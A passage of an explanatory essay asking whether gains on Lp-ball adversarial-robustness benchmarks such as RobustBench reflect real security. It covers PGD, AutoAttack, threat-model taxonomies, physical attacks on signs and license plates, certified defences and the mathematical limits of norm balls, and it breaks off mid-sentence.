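# Whether progress on Lp-ball robustness benchmarks measures meaningful security

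## What an Lp-ball benchmark measures

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The effect is best known in image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a horse may label it a truck after each pixel changes by a few shades. Researchers have known about this since 2013 and had written more than 3,000 papers on it by 2020.

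Researchers need a fixed test to compare defences. In the one most of them adopted, an attacker may change each picture up to a set limit, and the score is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. The limit is a distance measured with one of a family of formulas called Lp norms. The pictures within that distance of the original form a "ball" around it, which is why the test is called an Lp-ball benchmark. On the most popular one, an ordinary classifier scores zero and the best defended classifiers score about 74%. Researchers have long disagreed about whether that difference means better protection against people who attack real systems. The disagreement comes partly from what the score measures.

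### Distances, balls and budgets

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most scores in this field, contains 60,000 colour pictures in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck, and 10,000 of them form the test set. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide it by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1.

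Let x be the original list and δ the list of changes an attacker makes to it. An Lp norm, written ‖δ‖ₚ, measures the size of those 3,072 changes as a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The Lp ball of radius ε around x is the set of all pictures x + δ for which ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. The radius ε is the budget, the most change the attacker may make.

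For CIFAR-10, the usual perturbation budgets are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) takes both from earlier work, where they were chosen so that an image's true class should stay the same everywhere inside the ball.

Suppose an attacker shifts each of a picture's 3,072 values by 8/255, which looks like faint noise. The L∞ size of this change is 8/255, or 0.031, and its L2 size is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. If the attacker instead turns one black pixel white, three values move from 0 to 1, so the L∞ size is 1.0, the largest possible, and the L2 size is √3, or about 1.73. The two changes are almost the same size in L2, but the pixel change is about 32 times as large as the noise in L∞.

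Both changes are too big for the L2 budget of 0.5, so the table adds a weaker version of each.

| Change to a 32×32 picture | L∞ size | L2 size | Within 8/255 in L∞? | Within 0.5 in L2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifts by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | Yes, just | No |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1.0 | 1.73 | No | No |
| Every value shifts by 2/255 | 0.008 | 0.43 | Yes | Yes |
| One pixel goes from black to dark grey (0.25) | 0.25 | 0.43 | No | Yes |

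Neither ball contains the other, so a classifier with a perfect L∞ score could still fail on the dark grey dot, and one with a perfect L2 score could still fail on the faint noise. A person would recognise the horse in all four cases.

Besides the budget, the benchmark fixes what the attacker knows. RobustBench assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker can see the model's weights and compute with them. In computer security, a threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses the term more narrowly, to mean only the set of inputs within distance ε of the original.

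### From the ball to a score

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is stricter. For n test pictures xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and a classifier f, it is

robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of pictures i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies every point in the Lp ball around it correctly, so a single misclassified point makes it count as an error, however rare such points are. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the unmodified image is itself a point in the ball.

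Evaluators cannot check every point in the ball. Even counting only whole-number shades, each value has up to 17 settings within 8/255 of where it started, so the ball contains roughly 10^3,780 pictures. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Evaluators instead run an attack, which searches for one bad point, and count the pictures on which the search fails. A failed search does not prove that the ball is safe, so every such score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make a vulnerable classifier look robust. Other methods prove a lower bound, but they often understate robustness by a wide margin, and RobustBench does not use them to score models.

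The search has a precise target. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier, with weights θ, gives less probability to the correct label y. The worst-case perturbation is

δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible.

The standard way to look for the highest-loss point in the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made central to the field in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attack starts from a random point in the ball and computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether slightly raising each of the image's 3,072 values would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from its original, and repeats. Taking more steps can make the attack considerably stronger.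 One of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. To check whether PGD was missing much worse points, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random positions around each of a handful of images, and the final losses were very similar. From this they reasonably conjectured, but did not prove, that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

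Adversarial training uses the same attack as a defence. Mądry and colleagues defined it as choosing the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of the largest loss an attacker can reach inside the ball. The developer takes a batch of training pictures, runs PGD on them against the current network, and adjusts the weights so that the network gives the altered pictures their correct labels. Each new batch needs fresh attacks because the network has changed. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with the usual ten-step attack, one round of training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on normal pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with ordinary ones and found that those built for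 the 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy 7.6 percentage points lower, on average, than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The training attack and the scoring attack normally share one norm and one budget, so a benchmark score measures how well a model resists the kind of change it was trained on.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning, because PGD is easy to run badly. PGD's result depends on the loss and on the step size the evaluator chooses. If a developer multiplies all of a network's outputs by a large constant, the network's decisions stay the same, but the gradient of the usual loss can round to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network appears robust. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One uses the usual loss and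 the other uses a loss that rescaling does not affect. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 altered pictures on the model. The attacks run in sequence, each on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break, and a picture counts as correct only if all four fail. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, 13 of them scored over ten percentage points lower than reported. They offered it as a minimal test for new defences and said explicitly that it was not the ultimate attack. It is also slow. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) gives running times of about 115 and 177 hours on a single V100 graphics processor for the two top-ranked CIFAR-10 models.

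RobustBench is the public leaderboard that combines these parts. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, at the fixed budgets, and publish the clean and robust accuracy. They also invite adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence with knowledge of how it works. If such an attack brings the score below the AutoAttack figure, the leaderboard lists the lower number in a separate column as the best known robust accuracy and ranks the model by it. The entry rules exclude models that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify a picture, because standard attacks tend to fail on such models whether or not they are robust. Croce and colleagues concede that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred a narrower list with reliable numbers.

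### The current scores

In April 2026, a network from Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for the 8/255 budget, with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Its developers trained it on 300 million synthetic pictures, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures. Of the 10,000 test pictures, the network misclassifies 632 without an attack and another 1,997 under attacks within the budget. It classifies the remaining 7,371 correctly even under attack. An ordinary network at the bottom of the list has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

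Several higher figures have been published, but most measure something slightly different. MeanSparse, a modification of the Bartoldson network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel ranks it first on that score. RobustBench ranks it second because an adaptive attack lowers its score to 73.10%. In June 2026 the Bartoldson network was still the strongest existing CIFAR-10 model in the comparison in Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, scoring 74.1% in a fresh test. Wang raised this to 76.4% by replacing the network's final stage, but measured both figures with shortened attacks on a quarter of the test pictures. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reports 76.63% for a model with random components, a type that RobustBench does not admit. The closest rival on equal terms is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, from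 *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* by Wu, Song and colleagues. It reached 74.97% under the full AutoAttack but is missing from the April list. "About 74%" is a fair summary of these results. Bartoldson and colleagues predict a ceiling near 90%.

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but fall into 100 categories, and scores at the same budget are much lower. The leading entry on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%; Wu and colleagues report 44.07%, and the model with random components reaches 50.44%. Scores also depend on the norm. For CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5, the top score in the tables that Croce and colleagues publish with their software is 84.97%. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a weaker attack than 8/255 in L∞, so the higher score doesn't show that L2 attacks are closer to being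 solved.

### Three claims about the scores

Arguments about whether these numbers matter for security often run together three claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

The progress claim is that when robust accuracy goes up, systems in use become harder to attack. Mądry and colleagues came close to this view in 2017, when they called robustness against well-defined classes of attack "an important stepping stone towards fully resistant deep learning models".

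The weaker necessity claim is that a model which fails inside such a small ball cannot be secure, so security requires a high score, though a high score is far from enough. Croce and colleagues take this position, calling robustness to small Lp changes "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness". Someone can accept this claim and still reject the progress claim, because blocking one kind of attack does little against an attacker who has an easier one.

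On the testbed reading, the benchmark is worth studying as a simple, well-defined problem in worst-case reliability, whether or not any attacker keeps to the perturbation budget. Ian Goodfellow, one of the researchers who started the field, meant it as a toy problem. Bartoldson and colleagues reason similarly. They worry that if nobody can make a classifier robust on a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10, making much larger models robust may be impractical or impossible.

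## Threat-model analysis: whether any attacker is bound by a pixel budget

Progress on Lp-ball benchmarks measures meaningful security only if making a classifier robust inside the ball hinders real attackers. An attacker who can change an image freely, or send a different one, is barely hindered. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers must keep their changes too small to notice, and did not find one. Goodfellow, one of the five authors, had helped introduce the Lp-ball test a few years earlier and stated in the paper that he disagreed with part of its argument.

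Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an earlier input. Most research on defences used a much narrower definition. They found that well over fifty recent papers used roughly the rules of the Lp-ball benchmark, with each starting picture drawn at random from the test data. Many of these papers described higher robustness under these rules as a gain in security, so Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers follow them.

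### How much freedom attackers have

The paper's taxonomy sorts attackers mainly by what they are free to submit. The table starts with the most restricted attacker and gives an example scenario from the paper for each type.

| Kind of freedom | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person could detect | None found |
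| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | Walking past guards and a face-recognition camera into a place that has banned you |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain message or function | Getting spam or malware past a filter |
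| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pirate who streams the boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but viewers want the stream and will accept a cropped picture, a wide border or a film of a television screen. Pirates already use tricks like these. The banned visitors can choose which of them makes the attempt and can wear any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Spammers often draw an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. The phone thief has no onlookers to worry about and only needs to build something that works in front of the sensor.

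Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety often helps an attacker. One who leaves no visible trace can deny the attack more easily and may be able to repeat it for longer. But they treat subtlety as a preference rather than a requirement. If a subtle change fails, the attacker can make a larger one or start from another picture, and a defence that works only inside the ball stops neither. Such a defence can still make an attack riskier where being noticed has serious consequences for the attacker, but a robust accuracy score doesn't measure that added risk.

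One candidate for the empty cell is software that detects advertisements by their appearance on the page. Tramèr (2019), in *Developments in Adversarial Machine Learning*, argued that an advertiser trying to evade it must keep the page looking the same to the reader, but added that many kinds of change besides Lp-bounded ones would meet that condition.

The taxonomy also covers who moves first and whether the game repeats. Under the usual rules, the defender publishes one fixed model and the attacker then has unlimited time to study it. In spam filtering, the two sides take turns. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect samples and train on them, which is much easier than resisting every method an attacker might invent later.

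### Whether a cheaper attack exists

Defence papers tended to justify the pixel budget with a short example of an attack. For each example, Gilmer and colleagues asked whether the attacker would choose a tiny, computed change to an image over methods that need no machine learning.

The most common example is a stop sign with small alterations that make a self-driving car miss it. Anyone who wants the car to crash can knock the sign over, put a bag on it or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking the sign over defeats the classifier in any light and from any angle, whereas a subtle pattern takes expertise to make and may not work on the model inside the car. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even if nobody attacks them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences,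 adds that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

Researchers have since tried computed patterns on cars that people can buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested several published attacks on four car models from best-selling brands, using stickers meant to hide a sign from the car. Each attack was prepared on a public model and then tested by driving the real car past the sign. Of 30 combinations of sign, method, public model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although attacks on certain functions worked every time. One likely reason is that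 these cars store a detected sign until they have driven past it, so the sticker has to work at every moment when detection is possible. These results make knocking the sign over look even easier by comparison. The attacks also used printed patches, which a pixel budget would not allow.

In the face-recognition example, researchers printed patterns on glasses frames so that a system would mistake the wearer for someone on an approved list. If a guard stands at the door, the intruder has to fool the guard too, and a good prosthetic mask would fool both. If nobody is watching, the glasses don't need to look normal. Patterned clothing is now sold for the opposite purpose, avoiding recognition. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) warns buyers not to rely on it without serious testing, since the next version of the software may defeat it anyway.

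Malware fits the standard rules worst of all. Malware writers control the whole file and need only a program that still runs and does its damage. They already encrypt the harmful part and change the decryption code in each copy. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware writers would start from a randomly drawn malicious program and limit how many of the detector's features they change. Carlini (2021) later wrote of malware that "Lp perturbations don't matter".

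Another paper had described a hypothetical attack in which a cheque is altered slightly so that a cash machine reads a larger sum. A bank teller who looked at the stored image would see the true amount and reverse the payment, so a forger would do better with a traditional forgery, which also deceives people.

The licence plate example has changed most since 2018, when the imagined attacker was a driver avoiding traffic fines. A misread plate would only send the photograph to a human reviewer, and Gilmer and colleagues pointed to easier methods that also defeat the reviewer: a clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs, a retractable cover, or fake mud. But American police forces also use plate readers to record ordinary journeys, and that use has expanded. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) cites a campaign group's count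 of more than 130,000 of these cameras. A driver who objects to tracking has a reason to make the plate unreadable to software while keeping it readable to a police officer. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* describes a pattern by the YouTuber Ben Jordan that does this.

The law has also made some of these attacks riskier. Florida now makes it a crime even to own a device for hiding a plate, which would include the covers that Gilmer and colleagues called easier. The Florida Senate's *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties* (2025) also applies to anything designed to interfere with a plate's "detectability" or with recording it, so a subtle pattern may be no safer legally. Bitdefender reports that another designer puts a printed pattern on the car's bodywork rather than the plate. Many opponents of the cameras have used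 simpler methods. Anderson reports vandalism in at least 36 states, where people have sawn the cameras down, painted over them, stolen them or shot at them.

Some people now want attacks that others won't notice, which weakens the 2018 finding. But they still have no reason to stay within a pixel budget of 8/255. A driver can make the pattern on a license plate as strong as they like, as long as an officer can still read the number, which makes it a content-preserving or non-suspicious attack in the taxonomy.

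### The test set attack

In the paper's simplest attack, the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. If each picture is an independent draw and the classifier errs at rate r, the first error comes on try t with probability (1 − r)^(t−1) × r, and on average it comes on try 1/r. Both quantities depend only on the classifier's clean accuracy, 1 − r.

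| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Average tries (1/r) | Chance of an error within 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, very accurate | 99% | 100 | 18% |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench | 94.78% | 19 | 66% |
| Top-ranked defended network, April 2026 | 93.68% | 16 | 73% |
| Hypothetical | 93% | 14 | 77% |
| Mądry and colleagues' defended network, 2017 | 87.3% | 8 | 93% |

A defence that lowers clean accuracy therefore helps this attacker. The effect was large in 2018 because adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by many points. It is small for the best current network, against which the attacker needs about 16 tries, compared with 19 against an ordinary network.

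One error can be enough, because the attacker can send the same picture again. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked through a CIFAR-10 classifier with an error rate of 2%. An attacker who may submit 10,000 pictures finds a mistake after 50 on average and repeats it for the other 9,950, so the error rate under attack is 99.51%. For m submissions in total, it is

error rate under attack = (m − 1/r) / m.

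To hold this at 5% over 10,000 submissions, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 10,000. Goodfellow thinks that for many tasks no classifier could be that accurate, because some inputs are inherently ambiguous.

The same reasoning applies to robust accuracy, which takes the worst case over changes to each picture but averages across pictures. An attacker who can choose the starting picture will look for one that the classifier misclassifies after some change within the ball. At a robust accuracy of 73.71%, about one picture in four is vulnerable. Even at 99%, when one in a hundred would be, an attacker with a copy of the model could reliably find one offline before making any visible attempt.

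These calculations assume that failed tries have no consequences, that the attacker sees the result of each one, and that any picture will do. Goodfellow describes a guarded entrance where none of this holds. An intruder in patterned glasses whom the system rejects may be arrested, so a low error rate deters people from trying. If intruders can buy the same software and test it in private, the deterrent mostly disappears, though they still have to recruit somebody whose face happens to work. A person spreading fake images is in a far better position, because they can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts, see which ones a detector misses, and circulate any of those. Tramèr notes that the attack is poorly suited to advertisers, who would have to design many random advertisements. The attack is also weaker when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. With ten categories and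 mistakes spread evenly among them, Goodfellow's 50 tries become about 500.

### Which errors matter to an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that, when nobody knows what attackers will do, a classifier that misclassifies a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. They wanted researchers to treat any loss of clean accuracy as a loss of security until someone showed otherwise. Goodfellow disagreed in a subsection under his own name, arguing that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. He thought the frequency of errors matters for ordinary use. For security, he thought it matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable, and shared between models, so that an attack prepared on one works on another.

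His example is the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that moves every pixel value by ε in the direction the gradient gives. It produces exactly one altered version of each picture. That version is a single point, which has no volume, but most undefended classifiers get it wrong, and anyone who can compute the gradient can find it in one step.

Goodfellow would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. His co-authors' preference for clean accuracy is right if there are none, and robust accuracy is the right measure if every input is an attack. Both assumptions are unrealistic. The 2018 paper reproduces a comparison in which one defended model became the better choice once at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks within the budget. The current leaderboard gives a much lower threshold. If a share q of inputs are such attacks, the top-ranked network and the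 ordinary one are equally accurate when

93.68 × (1 − q) + 73.71 × q = 94.78 × (1 − q) + 0 × q,

which gives q of about 1.5%. Above that share the defended network makes fewer mistakes. This is a real improvement since 2018, and it undercuts the complaint that robustness costs more than it is worth. But it counts only attackers who stay within 8/255. Goodfellow notes that the same comparison could be made for other threat models, including the test set attack, and there the defended network would lose at every value of q.

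Gilmer and colleagues and Goodfellow also disagree about remedies. Gilmer and colleagues suggested reducing the ordinary error rate and the volume of mistakes. Goodfellow replied in 2019 that neither stops an attacker who repeats one mistake, and that any fixed model is a "sitting duck". He proposed models that keep changing after release. In his deliberately crude demonstration, the classifier stores every input it has seen and refuses to answer when one comes back, which reduces the error rate under the repeating attack to r or less. Attackers could evade this defence by adding a little noise to each copy, and an email filter that refused repeats would block messages legitimately sent to two people. Goodfellow offered the demonstration only as evidence that a changing defence can do something that no fixed one can.

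### Planning for attackers who have not appeared

Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, consider the lack of known attackers a weak reason to ignore an attack. They expect attackers wherever somebody gains from a system's mistakes. They also follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a defence should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. Because methods leak, a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance may fail without warning.

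They also give a reason that involves no attacker, and it is the most practical form of the testbed reading. Suppose a system fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an adversary who searches for failures may find it quickly. If a powerful search finds nothing, the system is unlikely to fail by accident.

These arguments support testing against a well-informed attacker, but they do not support the pixel budget. The benchmark's attacker knows more than most real ones, since few outsiders can read the weights of a commercial model, but has much less freedom to act. A cautious tester has good reason to overestimate what attackers know, and for the same reason should not assume that they will keep every change below 8/255. Carlini and colleagues call the Lp threat model "highly limited" but defend work on it as a useful exercise,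 chiefly because they think the necessity claim is almost certainly true.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no pixel budget, in which a classifier has to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers receive its code and weights and may submit any picture, as long as every human judge agrees on what it shows. The classifier may decline to answer, but it has to answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures, and one confident mistake counts as defeat. The main prize would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days. Because a single repeatable error loses, the contest is much closer to defending a real system than a benchmark that averages over 10,000 pictures is.

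Without a pixel budget, people have to inspect every attack. In an Lp benchmark, the original picture's correct label applies to everything in the ball, so a computer can score millions of attacks without a human judge. That convenience largely explains why the ball became standard. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow and his co-authors hoped a solution to this toy problem would carry over to other problems. By 2018, the best solutions were trained directly on the metric and did not seem to carry over.

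Catherine Olsson, who worked on the contest, drew the distinction that many later discussions use. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (Olsson, 2019) separates puzzles that researchers cannot yet solve from dangers posed by actual people with goals and means. She thought that machine-learning experts usually know the difference and that journalists and policy specialists often miss it. A puzzle can deserve years of work even if no attacker is involved. For example, small changes that people ignore but classifiers do not are worth studying because they show that people and classifiers recognise objects differently. Gilmer and colleagues made almost the same recommendation: either study a realistic threat, or give a reason for the work other than security. The distinction answers the objection that the testbed reading is irrelevant, but it does not justify reporting higher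 robust accuracy as a gain in security.

Parts of the 2018 critique described conditions at the time: the survey of defence papers, the failure to find anyone who needs subtlety, the low price of plate covers and the large loss of clean accuracy. Later events have weakened all of these points except the survey. The rest of the critique does not depend on the date. The formula 1/r is arithmetic, and an attacker who would prefer to be subtle can still attack openly when subtlety fails. The question about cheaper attacks is also still worth asking, although its answer changes with laws, prices and what attackers want.

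### Proofs that cover only the ball

A better attack may lower a leaderboard score. Certified defences remove that doubt by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. In randomised smoothing, the most widely applicable method, the defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ the share of votes for the winning category and p₂ the share for the runner-up, the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

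radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.64, comfortably more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5. In practice the defender uses cautious estimates of the two shares, because the vote is only a sample.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that such a proof is easy to misread, because it guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that labels every picture a cat, with the same large majority each time, gets a certificate for all of them. In a benchmark, the evaluator knows the correct labels and can discard the wrong answers, but the operator of a working system doesn't know them. If an attacker has already altered a picture, the system may certify the altered version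 with its false label. Attackers who see the certificates can even use them to avoid searching regions where no attack would succeed.

The guarantee also depends on the norm. A certificate for an L2 radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image covers all L∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255, less than a third of the usual L∞ budget. Rotating or shifting the image usually exceeds both limits. Goodfellow also argued in 2019 that a certified classifier that makes any mistakes on ordinary images is as vulnerable as an uncertified one to an attacker who finds a mistake and repeats it.

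Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that partial protection is better than none. They answer that the word "guarantee" may lead operators to neglect other precautions, which would make the certificate "security theater". That danger is mostly hypothetical for now, since by their own account research on certification is still far from deployment, and better documentation could fix a misleading description. It is harder to answer Gilmer and colleagues' objection that operators hardly ever know whether attackers will stay within the certified distance. The proof shows only that attackers who do stay within it cannot change the model's answer.

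## Mathematical arguments: whether the ball is a sound stand-in for harmless change

The necessity claim supports the benchmark only under conditions that some attackers and some budgets do not meet. The claim is that a classifier that fails inside the ball should also fail against any stronger attacker, who can do everything the benchmark's attacker can. This reasoning is valid under those conditions, even if no attacker obeys a pixel budget.

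### When robustness in the ball is necessary

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give definitions that make the argument precise. They define a threat model as a rule that lists, for each input x, the set N(x) of inputs an attacker may submit in its place. The adversarial risk L_N(f) is the average loss of a classifier f when the attacker always submits the input in N(x) that gives the highest loss. This extends the worst-case idea behind robust accuracy to any threat model.

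Let S be the Lp ball and T a larger set that contains it. The largest loss over a set cannot fall when the set grows, so L_T(f) ≥ L_S(f). If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, robust accuracy against T cannot be higher than robust accuracy in the ball. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 network therefore gets at most 73.71% of the test pictures right against any attacker who can reach every point within 8/255. Someone who has a copy of the model and uploads image files to a website is nearly such an attacker.

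The inequality gives no limit in the other direction. A classifier could score 100% in the ball and 0% against T. Dai and colleagues do bound the difference between the two risks, using how much the classifier's internal features change across T. If h(x) is the list of features that the network computes before its final stage, they define

V(h, T) = the average, over inputs x, of the largest distance between h(x₁) and h(x₂) for any x₁ and x₂ in T(x).

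The extra risk from T is at most V(h, T) multiplied by two constants, which limit how sharply the final stage and the loss can change as the features change. But defenders do not know T, so they cannot calculate V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore assume that some function of the variation across S limits the variation across T, and measuring robust accuracy does not test that assumption.

### Where the argument breaks down

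Some attackers cannot reach the whole ball. A person who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot set the camera's pixel values individually, and there may be no sticker that produces a point that fools the classifier. Malware writers can reach only the feature values of working programs. An attacker who uses the test set attack reaches only the centre of each ball. A classifier with a robust accuracy of zero could resist any of these attackers. The definition of risk also assumes that the attacker finds the worst point in the ball, which an attacker without the weights may fail to do.

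Training a classifier for the ball can raise its score but reduce its security, even where a high score is necessary for security. The inequality compares two threat models for one fixed classifier, but training produces a new classifier. Suppose the old one scores 50% in the ball and 40% against a stronger attacker, and the new one scores 70% and 30%. Both satisfy the inequality, but the new classifier ranks higher on the leaderboard and is less accurate against the stronger attacker.

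The argument also assumes that every picture in the ball has the same true label as the original. If that is false, a classifier that always gave the true label would lose points, and a perfect score would be neither necessary nor desirable.

### What the ball leaves out and what it lets in

An ideal ball would contain every change that people consider harmless and no others. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) showed in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that Lp balls can leave out changes people consider harmless and include changes they don't.

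A one-pixel sideways shift is hard to notice, but for most pictures it is a large change in any Lp norm because every pixel takes its neighbour's value, as Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in their critique of the benchmark's rules. Sharif and colleagues measured two slightly shifted or rotated CIFAR-10 pictures that a network misclassified, a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83 and the L∞ distance at least 0.87, about 32 and 28 times the usual budgets. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models trained on L∞ attacks remain vulnerable to such small rotations and shifts.

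A larger ball would not solve this. Gilmer and colleagues attacked a defended network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels. Nobody had broken the network within its L∞ budget of 0.3. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only background pixels outside a margin around each digit, its robust accuracy fell to 0%. A ball large enough to contain the altered images would also contain images of other digits. Drawing a straight line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and without access to the weights.

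Sharif and colleagues tested the opposite failure by asking 399 people to label pictures. One group saw ordinary pictures, a second saw pictures altered to fool only a network, and a third saw pictures altered by a similar amount, but to fool people as well.

| Size of the change | Correct labels, unaltered | Correct labels, altered to fool the network | Correct labels, altered to fool people too |
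|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A small Lp distance therefore does not guarantee that two pictures show the same thing. But the two CIFAR-10 distances are 12 times and about three times the usual budgets, and Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at smaller distances. The study is strong evidence against using a norm as a general measure of perception, but only weak evidence against the 8/255 benchmark.

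An Lp ball can omit many harmless changes and still be a valid test, as long as the true label stays constant inside it, so its norm doesn't have to meet the standard of a measure of perception. In the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared norms by how reliably nearby pictures share the same correct label. With the digit 1 excluded, the closest two MNIST pictures from different classes in L1 distance are a 7 and a 9. Under L0 (the number of changed values), L1 (the sum of the changes) and L2, such pairs can be closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. In L∞ the same 7 and 9 are 0.996 apart, almost the maximum of 1. This comparison explains why L∞ became popular and why the label is the right thing to check.

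### Classifiers that ignore real changes

A classifier that gives the same answer throughout a ball is wrong wherever the true label changes inside it. Ordinary networks already ignore many meaningful changes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet picture without changing a network's hidden activations. Training networks to be robust within the ball can make this worse, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument and the experiments.

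Let O(x) be the label that people would give to picture x, and start from a picture that the classifier f gets right. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure within distance ε:

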